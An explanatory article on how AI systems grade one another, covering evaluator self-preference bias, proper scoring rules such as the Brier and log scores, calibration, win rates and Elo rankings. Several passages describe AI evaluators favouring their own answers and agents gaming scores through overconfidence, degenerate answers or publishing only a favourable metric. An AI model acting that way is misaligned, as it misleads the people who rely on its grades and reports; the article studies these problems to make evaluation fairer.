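# Common metrics for comparing AI agents when one agent evaluates another

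## How one AI system grades another, and what a common metric is

Evaluating an AI system means measuring how well it does a task. For a long time, most grading was done by people or by simple programs that compared a system's output with a reference text. People are slow and expensive graders, and text comparison works poorly for essays, summaries and other work with many acceptable answers. Developers therefore began to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as graders. In this practice, called "LLM-as-a-judge", the model receives an answer and some instructions, then returns a score, a preference or a critique. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that these verdicts are now used to rank competing models, supply rewards during training and filter synthetic training data. Grading errors can therefore affect later models as well as rankings.

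Because the graders are models, a model often grades its competitors and sometimes itself. The winner then depends on the quality of the answers, which model graded them, and the rule used to turn the grades into a result.

### The parts of an assessment

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) gives a toy example in which a user asks a model for a sentence all in lower case, and the model replies "Here is a sentence". The request is the *task*, and the model that replied is the *author*. Another model, the *evaluator*, checks the reply against a *criterion*, "The sentence is all in lowercase", and returns a *verdict*, which here is "not met" because of the capital H. A *metric* combines the verdicts from many tasks into a number, such as the share of criteria that the author satisfied. A short program could check this criterion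 and so provide an *answer key*, a source of correct verdicts that does not depend on the evaluator. Much of the work that evaluators grade has no answer key.

You et al. write the simplest form of judging as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the answer under assessment, C is the material that comes with it (criteria, reference answers, examples), J is the evaluator and ŷ is the verdict. The formula has no term for the answer's author, and ideally authorship would make no difference. It can still affect the verdict through self-preference, an evaluator's tendency to judge its own answers more favourably than their quality warrants, which a name on the answer or a familiar style can trigger. The formula also leaves out the metric, which is applied only after the verdicts exist, so a change of metric can reorder the authors without changing any verdict.

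*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports from earlier experiments that language models often follow their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. They also mix up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Two evaluators with the same instructions may therefore be grading different things.

Evaluators also differ in what they can see. One that only reads has just the text it is given, so if an AI agent writes in its log that it fixed a program, the evaluator cannot find out whether the program now runs. You et al. use the term "agent-as-a-judge" for evaluators that can check such claims. Such an evaluator checks the work by running the code, opening a file or looking up a source, and adds the result to its notes. It may use those notes to choose its next check, and it gives a verdict at the end.

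### Five formats for a verdict

One of the usual formats is a *single score*, or pointwise rating, in which the evaluator rates one answer on a fixed scale, commonly 1 to 10. In the lower-case example, it might give "Here is a sentence" a 6, since the reply is fluent and only the capital is wrong. A stricter evaluator with the same opinion of the reply might give it a 3, and a reader couldn't tell from the scores that the two agree.

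In a *pairwise choice*, the evaluator picks the better of two replies instead of scoring them on a scale. If the task was to write in lower case, for example, it should pick "here is a sentence" over "Here is a sentence". The order of the replies can sway the choice, so Pombal and colleagues ran every comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and recorded a tie when the two runs produced different winners. In their tests, self-preference was most severe in this format.

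For a *ranking of many*, we can add a third reply, "HERE IS A SENTENCE". A sensible evaluator puts the lower-case reply first, the one with a single capital second and the one in all capitals last. The evaluator can produce this list directly, or researchers can build it by sorting single scores or by running a tournament of pairwise choices, as *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes.

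*Rubric items* are yes-or-no checks. "Here is a sentence" fails "all in lowercase" but passes "is one sentence", so it scores one point out of two. The shouted reply gets the same score, although the ranking placed one above the other. Changing only the grading format therefore changed the result.

Finally, the evaluator can give a *stated probability*, say 0.05, that the reply satisfies the request. This shows how certain the evaluator is, but scoring the probability requires knowing the right answer.

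Real leaderboards combine these metrics. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes an index based on nine tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists test-suite passes, rubric checks, pairwise comparisons, accuracy and hallucination rate among its measures. For one test, the firm converts rubric results into hypothetical head-to-head matches and combines them with real pairwise results in an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses, as in chess). To include that rating in the index, the firm subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a model rated 1,000 contributes 0.25. The formula is reasonable, but a different way of converting scores between tests could change the order of models with similar scores.

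### Scoring oneself, a peer, or oneself against a peer

Suppose a lenient evaluator passes a quarter of the rubric items it should fail. If it scores only itself, its score is too high, but a reader who knows about the leniency can adjust for it. If it scores only its peers and is equally lenient to all of them, every score rises but their ranking stays the same on average.

When an evaluator scores itself against a peer, the winner can depend on whether it is equally lenient to both. Suppose each system satisfies 60 of 100 items. If the evaluator wrongly passes 10 of its own 40 failures and 5 of the peer's, it wins 70 to 65 even though the work is of equal quality. Pombal and colleagues measure this bias by dividing the rate at which an evaluator wrongly passes its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. In this example, the ratio is 2. An evaluator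 that is equally lenient to all models scores 1, so the ratio separates self-preference from general leniency.

The scoring rule can do the same damage. An answer that satisfies one of two rubric items gets 50% under partial credit and 0% under an all-or-nothing rule. An evaluator that used partial credit for itself and all-or-nothing for its peer would score its own answer 50 points higher than an identical answer from the peer. Nobody would write that into a protocol, but an evaluator comes close to it when it reads a criterion loosely for one author and strictly for another.

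Evaluators therefore need a *common metric*, which is one scoring rule that the organisers fix in advance and every evaluator applies in the same way to every author. A common metric makes unfairness easier to find, although it does not make an evaluator fair. When two evaluators apply the same rule to the same answers and reach different scores, the difference must come from their judgements.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, sets out official guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It allows testers to vary the prompts and settings that produce the answers to suit the purpose of a test, but says the scoring criteria, rubrics and graders should always be the same. It also asks testers to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Consistent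 evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge", however, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on which NIST, the US standards institute, invited comments until the end of March 2026.

Using the same graders for every system can still produce biased results when a grader is also one of the systems being compared. In its test of office work, Artificial Analysis reduces this bias by using panels of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One panel member decides each rubric check, and the same member decides that check for every system. Every system's work is therefore graded by the same mix of models, which reduces the effect of any one grader's favouritism but doesn't remove it.

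### The metrics in brief

Some metrics measure authors, others measure evaluators, and several can do both. Accuracy, for instance, may mean the share of questions an author got right or the share of verdicts an evaluator got right.

| Metric | What it measures | A small example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of answers or verdicts that match the answer key | 8 matches in 10: 0.80 |
| Win rate | The share of head-to-head comparisons that an author wins | 12 wins in 20: 60% |
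| Rank | An author's place after sorting by some score | 0.82, behind 0.90 and ahead of 0.75: second |
| Rubric points | The share of stated criteria that an answer satisfies, sometimes with weights | 3 criteria of 4: 75% |
| Brier score | The mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1; lower is better | 0.9 on an answer that proves right: 0.01; on one that proves wrong: 0.81 |
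| Calibration | The match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right | Good: answers with 80% confidence prove right 8 times in 10 |
| Expected calibration error | The average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence | One group with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy: 0.20 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance | 90% agreement where chance gives 50%: 0.80 |
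| Correlation | How closely two sets of scores rise and fall together | An evaluator always exactly one point below the human: 1.0 |
| Mean absolute error | The average distance between two sets of scores | The same evaluator: 1 point |

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Kappa needs a human baseline, since human experts do not agree perfectly either. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares each evaluator's kappa with the ten kappas between pairs of five human annotators.

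### Why two gradings of the same answers disagree

Bias is the first explanation that comes to mind. An evaluator is biased if it can identify the better answer but still favors its own.

But an evaluator may also prefer its own answer because it cannot tell which answer is correct. Suppose it answered a question wrongly, a rival answered correctly, and, when shown both answers, it prefers its own with a probability of 40%. This could be self-preference, or the evaluator may simply be guessing, since it got the question wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by replacing the evaluator's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and asking again. If the probability stays at 40%, the evaluator cannot recognise a wrong answer to this question, whoever wrote it. If it drops to 25%, the 15-point difference is self-preference.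 This control removes a good part of the bias reported in earlier experiments.

Even when the evaluator makes no mistake, two sound metrics can rank the same agents differently because they measure different things. Suppose agent A answers ten questions, gets eight right and claims complete certainty every time. Agent B gets seven right, and states a 0.9 probability of being correct for each of those and 0.2 for each of the three it gets wrong. A has the higher accuracy, 0.80 to 0.70, but B has a much better Brier score, 0.019 to 0.20 (lower is better), because its probabilities showed which of its answers to doubt. Accuracy matters more to a user who must act on every answer, while B is more useful to one who can double-check the doubtful answers.

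The same thing happens when people grade the evaluators. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a hypothetical evaluator that consistently scores 0.3 points below human graders. Its correlation with them is excellent (0.95), but its kappa is middling (0.45), because it puts the answers in nearly the right order while scoring them too low. The low scores matter little if the goal is to rank answers, but they matter a great deal in an exam with a pass mark. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports correlations for the ordering of systems, mean absolute error for the distance from human grades, and kappa for the pass/fail decision.

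The remedy depends on which of these causes is at work. A more capable evaluator helps if the problem is weakness, but it may not reduce bias. If accuracy and the Brier score give conflicting results, a more capable or less biased evaluator will not resolve the conflict.

Published work makes such disputes hard to avoid. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, carried out a scoping review, a survey that maps the methods of a field, of studies in which a language model graded medical or health-related output. From 541 records they kept 134 studies. They sorted the metrics into nine categories, most of which hold several metrics. The one for reliability includes raw agreement, Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha, the intraclass correlation coefficient and Gwet's AC1 and AC2. Other categories cover correlations, classification scores, error sizes, win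 rates, overlap with reference texts and rubric scales. (Not everything on the list concerns agreement; one category is running time and cost.)

Some of this variety is justified. Li and colleagues observe that the form of the verdict guides the choice of metric: kappa or intraclass correlation for categories and ordered grades, correlation for continuous scores, and win rates for pairwise choices. But results reported in different metrics cannot be combined across studies. Raw agreement with human experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in 10 studies, with a median of 0.78, and correlation from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. These figures cover at most 36 of the 134 studies. Li and colleagues sensibly decline to pool them, because the three medians come from different studies and different scales, and raw agreement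 includes agreement by chance.

A common metric has to specify the answer key as well as the formula. In one of the reviewed studies, the same evaluator's "agreement" was 0.83 when a match with at least one expert counted as correct, and 0.51 when it had to match the majority of experts.

Researchers can study these metrics in several ways, each with its own limits. Mathematical analysis can prove what a metric rewards, but not how a particular model behaves. Experiments with unit tests or other answer keys can show whether a grader's praise is deserved, but only for work that has a key. Hiding or swapping the author's name can show whether the name itself affects the verdict. Having every model grade every other shows how much a ranking depends on the grader, but without a key it cannot establish which grader is right. Re-analyses keep the old answers and change only the metric or its controls,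 so any new winner must result from that change. Live forecasting contests ask models about events that have not yet happened, so no model can have memorised the outcomes, but scoring has to wait for the events.

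## What theory says about the Brier score and other probability scores

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters could game the scoring systems of the day, because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they expected. The same problem arises when an AI agent states how confident it is in its own answer or in a rival's, and the same mathematics applies.

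The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes. Brier counted "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his original scale ran from 0 to 2. The version now usual for yes-or-no questions counts only one of them and runs from 0 to 1. In Brier's worked example, rain fell on three occasions out of ten and the forecaster scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale. A forecaster who said "30%" every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, the best possible score from repeating a single number.

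### Why an honest report scores best

Suppose an agent believes that its answer is right with probability p, and reports r. If the answer is right, the penalty is (1 − r)². If it is wrong, the penalty is r². The agent therefore expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pr + r², which equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The report r doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (r − p)² is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the agent expects the lowest penalty when it reports exactly what it believes. An agent that is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50%, and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

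Without the square, the Brier score would not reward honest reporting. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson compare it with a linear score, which uses the absolute difference between report and outcome. If an agent believes an event has probability p and reports r, its expected linear penalty is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, or p + (1 − 2p)r. This is a straight line in r, so the lowest penalty is at one end. The agent does best by reporting 1 if p is above 50% and 0 if p is below 50%, which means the linear score rewards overconfidence. For example, an agent that is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.42 if it reports 0.7, but only 0.30 if it reports 1.

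A score is proper if no report has a better expected score than the agent's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the Brier score is strictly proper and that accuracy is proper but not strictly so. Accuracy gives a right answer the same credit at 51% confidence as at 100%, so an agent that exaggerates its confidence scores the same as one that reports it honestly. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept accuracy as a sanity check on yes-or-no forecasts but never as the primary metric.

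Under a proper score, an agent minimises its expected penalty by reporting what it believes, but that belief can be false. Propriety also assumes that the agent has a definite belief and reports whatever minimises its expected penalty. This is a reasonable assumption for a model trained on the score, but less obviously so for one that is only tested with it. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence, which they caution may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. On their four-option questions, a model that guesses at random and states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that.

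### The logarithmic score

The other widely used proper score is the logarithmic (log) score. Its penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability the agent gave to what happened. Some authors drop the minus sign, so that higher is better. With belief p and report r, the expected penalty is −p ln(r) − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope is zero only at r = p, where it reaches its minimum, so the log score is also strictly proper. But the two scores treat mistakes very differently.

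| Probability given to what happened | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes being 99% sure of something false only slightly more than being 90% sure of it. The log score penalizes it twice as much, and a single mistake made with 100% certainty makes the average penalty infinite. Graders therefore often cap the probabilities. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) keeps them between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the log penalty to about 6.9.

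Gneiting and Raftery also explain the difference in terms of many hypothetical users, who each act on a forecast once its probability passes some threshold. A user who would suffer badly from a missed fault might act at 1%, while another might wait for 90%. A proper score for yes-or-no events adds up the losses of all these users, and proper scores differ in how much weight they give to each threshold. The Brier score weights every threshold q equally. The log score uses the weight 1/(q(1 − q)), which is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%. The log score therefore suits work in which the difference between "very unlikely" and "almost impossible" matters.

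### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score by itself doesn't tell a reader what an agent did badly. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split it into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, we group the forecasts by stated probability. An agent in the previous section gave 0.9 to each of its seven right answers and 0.2 to each of its three wrong ones, for a Brier score of 0.019.

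*Reliability* measures calibration, and despite the name, lower values are better. For each group, we square the gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that were right, then weight it by the group's share of all answers. Adding these up gives 0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.019 here.

*Resolution* measures how well the agent separates its right answers from its wrong ones. We compare each group's share of right answers with the overall share of 0.7, which gives 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21. Higher resolution is better, so the formula subtracts it.

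*Uncertainty* is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. An agent would get this score by stating 70% every time. The sum is 0.019 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.019, which matches the Brier score. This agent separated its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly, and it lost points only because it stated 0.9 and 0.2 where 1 and 0 would have been justified.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives equivalent definitions of reliability and resolution that are easier to remember. The forecasts are first corrected by replacing each stated probability with the share of answers in its group that turned out right. Reliability is how much this correction improves the Brier score, and resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than always stating the overall average. The same subtractions work for the log score and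 any other score.

The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can repair poor reliability but cannot improve resolution. A user with enough past results can learn that an agent's "90%" means 70% in practice, but if the agent says 70% about everything, no correction will show which answers to doubt. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable forecasts are easy to produce when they need not carry much information. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only reliability, not resolution. It uses absolute gaps where Murphy's reliability term uses squared gaps.

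### Ten questions and two winners

Two agents answer the same ten questions with two possible answers each. Agent A states 60% confidence every time and gets six right. Agent B states 100% confidence every time and gets seven right.

| Metric | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% | B |
| Questions won | 3 | 7 | B |
| Mean absolute error | 0.48 | 0.30 | B |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.30 | A |
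| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.30 | A |
| Log score, as a penalty | 0.67 | infinite | A |

The Brier score gives A a penalty of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 for each of its six right answers and 0.6² = 0.36 for each of its four wrong answers. The total is 2.4, or 0.24 per question. B gets no penalty for its seven right answers and a penalty of 1 for each of its three wrong ones, which averages 0.30 per question.

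The number of questions won comes from comparing the same penalties one question at a time. When B is right, its penalty of 0 beats A's, which is either 0.16 or 0.36. When B is wrong, its penalty of 1 loses. B therefore wins seven questions to three, although A has the better average. This happens because B loses by larger margins than it wins by, and a win rate counts every win equally, whatever the margin.

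The ECE puts all of each agent's predictions in one group. A's ECE is 0 because its confidence of 60% matches its accuracy, and B's is 0.30 because its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 points. One mistake made with certainty would have been enough to make B's log penalty infinite. If the organisers capped all probabilities at 99.9%, B's penalty would be 2.07, about three times A's.

Ten questions are far too few to show that B knows more than A. Even a perfectly calibrated agent that is 60% confident in each answer gets exactly six out of ten right only about a quarter of the time. But more data would not settle the dispute. If the agents got 600 and 700 answers right out of 1,000, luck would matter little, and each row of the table would still have the same winner as it does now.

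Murphy's split shows where the disagreement comes from. A has a reliability term of 0 and an uncertainty term of 0.24, while B has 0.09 and 0.21. (The uncertainty terms differ even though the questions are the same, because the event being forecast is "my answer is right", which happens more often for B.) Both have zero resolution, since neither varies its confidence. B scores worse only because of its reliability term, which a user can correct for. A user who knows B's record can read its "100%" as 70%, which lowers B's Brier score to 0.21, ahead of A's 0.24. A is still safer for a user who takes stated confidence at face value.

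If each agent can choose the metric, A can truthfully claim to be better by publishing its Brier score, and B can do the same by publishing its accuracy. A proper score does not prevent this, because it affects only the probabilities agents report, not which score they publish afterwards.

Choosing the metric in advance helps. If the organisers had announced the Brier score beforehand, and B had known that it was right about 70% of the time, B would have had good reason to report 70% confidence. It would then have won every row of the table except ECE, where the two would have tied at zero. If B was instead sincerely certain of all ten answers, its worse Brier score is fair.

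### Choosing among proper scores

Announcing before an evaluation that it will use "a proper score" is not specific enough, because there are infinitely many. Every proper score ranks an agent first in the long run if that agent reports the true probabilities given all the available information. Real agents fall short of that, so different proper scores can rank them differently. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that this disagreement can persist even with infinite data.

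The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper, but they can rank the same two agents differently. For example, agent C answers ten questions correctly with 65% confidence each time, while agent D gets nine right and one wrong with 99% confidence each time. D has the better Brier score (0.098 versus 0.123, where lower is better), but C has the better log score (0.43 versus 0.47) because D's one mistake accounts for nearly all of D's log penalty.

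The literature offers limited guidance on which proper score to choose. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) found no clear criterion for preferring one to another, and *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) describes work on the question as very sparse. Waghmare and Ziegel advise choosing the score that fits the application. They report that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, another such site, uses the log score. Li (2025), in *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*, prefers the Brier score because it is easy to interpret, but describes a hypothetical case in which the model with the better Brier score would earn less by betting.

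Turtel and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the choice of score matters in practice. They trained five copies of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, each with a different proper score as its reward, and tested them on 965 new questions. The copies trained on the Brier score and the log score each did best on the score they were trained on. However, the Brier-trained copy's lead on the Brier score was tiny, at 0.1648 to 0.1653, and small gaps of this kind proved unstable when the researchers repeated these two runs with other random seeds.

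Another of the five rewards puts most of its weight on thresholds near 50%. The copy trained on it finished with an ECE of 0.095, compared with 0.043 for the copy trained on the log reward and 0.110 for the original model. The size of the gap fits the theory that a reward with little weight on extreme probabilities does little to make a model's extreme probabilities accurate. But each reward had only one training run, so the comparison is suggestive at best and doesn't settle how the five rank.

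### What propriety leaves open

The derivation above took the agent's answer as given, but an agent usually chooses its answer as well as its confidence. An honest agent expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is close to 0 or 1. An agent graded on the Brier score alone could therefore answer "banana" to every history question, state 0% confidence, and receive a perfect score.

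*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows that adding a point for each correct answer fixes this problem with the Brier score but can fail with the log score. If an honest agent gets one point for correctness minus the Brier penalty, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², where p is the probability that its answer is right. This rises with p, so the agent does best by giving its most likely answer. With the log score, the expected reward is p + p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which falls until p reaches about 0.27 and then rises. An answer with a 1% chance of being right earns −0.05 on average, and one with a 50% chance earns −0.19, so an agent whose best answer has a 50% chance would do better to give one it knows is almost certainly wrong. This is a good reason to prefer the Brier score for agents that pick their own answers, even though both scores are strictly proper.

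Another limit of propriety is that honest forecasts have the best expected score but not necessarily the best chance of finishing first. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a series of flips of a coin that has a hidden bias. It lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both cases are equally likely. An honest forecaster gives a 50% probability of heads for every flip and gets a log penalty of 0.69 per flip. A gambler who always says two thirds averages 0.64 if the bias is towards heads and 0.87 if it is towards tails, which is worse on average. But if a second gambler always says one third, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster over a long series.

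Real questions often share a hidden cause. For example, one election can affect dozens of policy forecasts. A leaderboard of many models may then rank an overconfident model first because its guess happened to be right. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models bet like this on purpose. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods so that one lucky guess cannot decide the result.

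Finally, the answer key may contain errors, and a proper score rewards an agent for predicting the key's entries even when they are wrong. Suppose an event is impossible, but the key has a 5% chance of wrongly recording that it happened. An agent that predicts 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.05, and one that predicts 5% does only slightly better, at 0.0475. Under the log score, the first agent's expected penalty is infinite and the second's is 0.20. A 5% error rate is realistic, since Paleka and colleagues cite rates of 1% to 5% for questions that an automated search resolved.

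### Rare events and mixed sets of questions

Averaging Brier scores over questions of different difficulty is also a problem, because some questions leave less room for improvement than others. If an event happens with frequency b, a forecaster who always states b has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. Perfect foresight about the rare event can therefore improve the expected score by only 0.0475.

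Paleka and colleagues consider 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips, and scores (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers its coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, and scores about 0.10 overall. The second has the better (lower) average Brier score, although a user worried about rare disasters would much prefer the first.

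The log score narrows the gap but doesn't eliminate it. If the second forecaster reaches a Brier score of 0.15 on the coin flips by being right 82% of the time at 82% confidence, the log penalties are 0.347 for the rare-event expert and 0.338 for the other. Reporting the two kinds of question separately is a more direct solution, because it lets readers see both forecasters' strengths.

Another option is to divide each score by a baseline, as meteorologists do with *skill scores*, which give 0 to a reference forecast and 1 to a perfect one. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier score the benefit of misreporting fades as the number of forecasts grows. Jolliffe and Stephenson add that using a base rate from separate, earlier data avoids the problem, because the agents' results then cannot affect the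 baseline. Without such data, it is safest to compare agents only on exactly the same questions.

Calibration has the opposite weakness, since it can favour a forecaster who doesn't try to tell cases apart. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20% of the favourites win rather than the predicted 10%. But the second forecast is more useful, and both proper scores are better for it (lower is better). Its Brier score is 0.0085, against 0.0099 for the first forecast, and its log penalty is 0.032, against 0.056.

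The ECE in this example also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. The better forecaster's ECE is about 0.01 when the favourites and the others are in separate groups, but it drops to 0.00025 when all 100 forecasts are in one group, because the errors nearly cancel. A protocol that uses ECE therefore has to fix both the formula and the groups in advance.

Paleka and colleagues conclude that every common metric has problems and recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the log score. Reporting all three makes it harder for an agent to publish only its best result. However, the three measures are not independent. In the ten-question example, A does better on all of them because each penalises B's overconfidence, and none shows that B got more answers right. The report should therefore include accuracy as well. If the organisers want a single winner, they still have to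 say beforehand which score decides.

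## What theory says about win rates and rankings built from them

A win rate counts every win equally, so agent B could win seven questions to three in the ten-question example and still have the worse Brier score. The same happens with ordinary test scores. Suppose two agents attempt five tasks, each marked out of 100.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
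| Agent A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 50 | 4 |
| Agent B | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 90 | 62 | 1 |

Agent A beats agent B by 5 points on each of four tasks and loses the other by 80, so A has an 80% win rate but B has the higher mean. The win rate discards those margins. B is the better choice if A's score of 10 on the task it lost means that it wrecked the user's files, while A is better if the tasks are contests in which only first place counts.

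The mean, however, requires comparable scales across tasks. If task 5 had been marked from 0 to 10, A would have scored 1 and B 9. The means would then be 48.2 for A and 45.8 for B, so A would come first on the mean as well as the win rate. A change of units cannot affect the win rate, which makes it attractive when the tasks have nothing in common.

### Dependence on opponents and tasks

Many automatic leaderboards compare every agent with a fixed baseline agent. If the baseline scores 58 on each of the five tasks, A beats it on four and B on one. If it scores 50 on each, A still beats it on four, but B beats it on all five. Which agent ranks higher therefore depends on the baseline, even though neither agent's work has changed.

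In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of baseline affects rankings on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions on which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. They used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and produced 20 rankings by using each of 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models held the same place in every ranking, and on average two rankings gave 61% of the models the same place. These figures overstate the instability, because a swap between two neighbouring models changes both their places, but a developer who could pick the baseline would still have something to gain.

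Rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) made 500 random splits of 12 language-model benchmarks into two sets of six. In 92% of the splits, the two halves had different top models, and on average 2.83 of the top five changed. Among the stronger half of the models, the 12 benchmarks carried only about as much information as five independent ones. Some instability is expected, because near-ties at the top are likely with so many models and six benchmarks give a less stable ranking than 12. Still, a model's first place is not very informative if it depends on which half of the benchmarks is used.

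### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

A plain win rate is unfair when agents face different opponents, because beating a strong one should count for more. Rating systems correct for this. The best known is Elo, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. It gives each agent i a rating r_i and predicts

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

In the Elo system, two agents with equal ratings each have a 50% predicted chance of winning. A 100-point lead raises the higher-rated agent's chance to 64%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%. After each match, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted results, so an upset changes them more than an expected win does.

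The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, uses the same curve in different units:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

One unit of β equals about 174 Elo points. In practice, Elo and Bradley–Terry differ in how the ratings are fitted. Elo updates its ratings after each match, so they keep moving with the latest results. Bradley–Terry software usually takes all the matches at once and finds the ratings that make the observed results most likely. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) notes that fitting all the matches at once converges to the true ratings, if true ratings exist, while updating match by match does not. Many leaderboards fit a Bradley–Terry model and publish the result on the Elo scale.

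Under the best-fitting ratings, each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. So if every pair of agents meets equally often, the ratings put the agents in the same order as their win rates. Like win rates, the ratings don't reflect how large each win was. In the five-task example, A's 4–1 record puts it 241 Elo points ahead of B, whatever the margins were.

Both models assume that a single number describes each agent against every opponent and on every task, so odds should multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Real judgements deviate from this. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. The deviation is small, but it is enough to change a model's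 rank when the baseline changes.

A single rating can also put the wrong agent first. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, give an example with five votes on three agents. Two votes rank them A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*, the candidate that wins every head-to-head contest. But A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C only six, because A beats B in all five votes. Fitting Elo ratings to these results puts A about 53 points above C and predicts that A will beat C 58% of the time, though A beat C in only 40% of the votes.

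### Cycles

Sometimes no agent beats all the others. Here are three agents' scores on three tasks.

| | Coding | Writing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| Agent B | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| Agent C | 50 | 70 | 80 |

Three agents can have a consistent order on each task but not overall. Suppose A beats B on coding and maths, B beats C on coding and writing, and C beats A on writing and maths. The overall results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no ranking can agree with all three.

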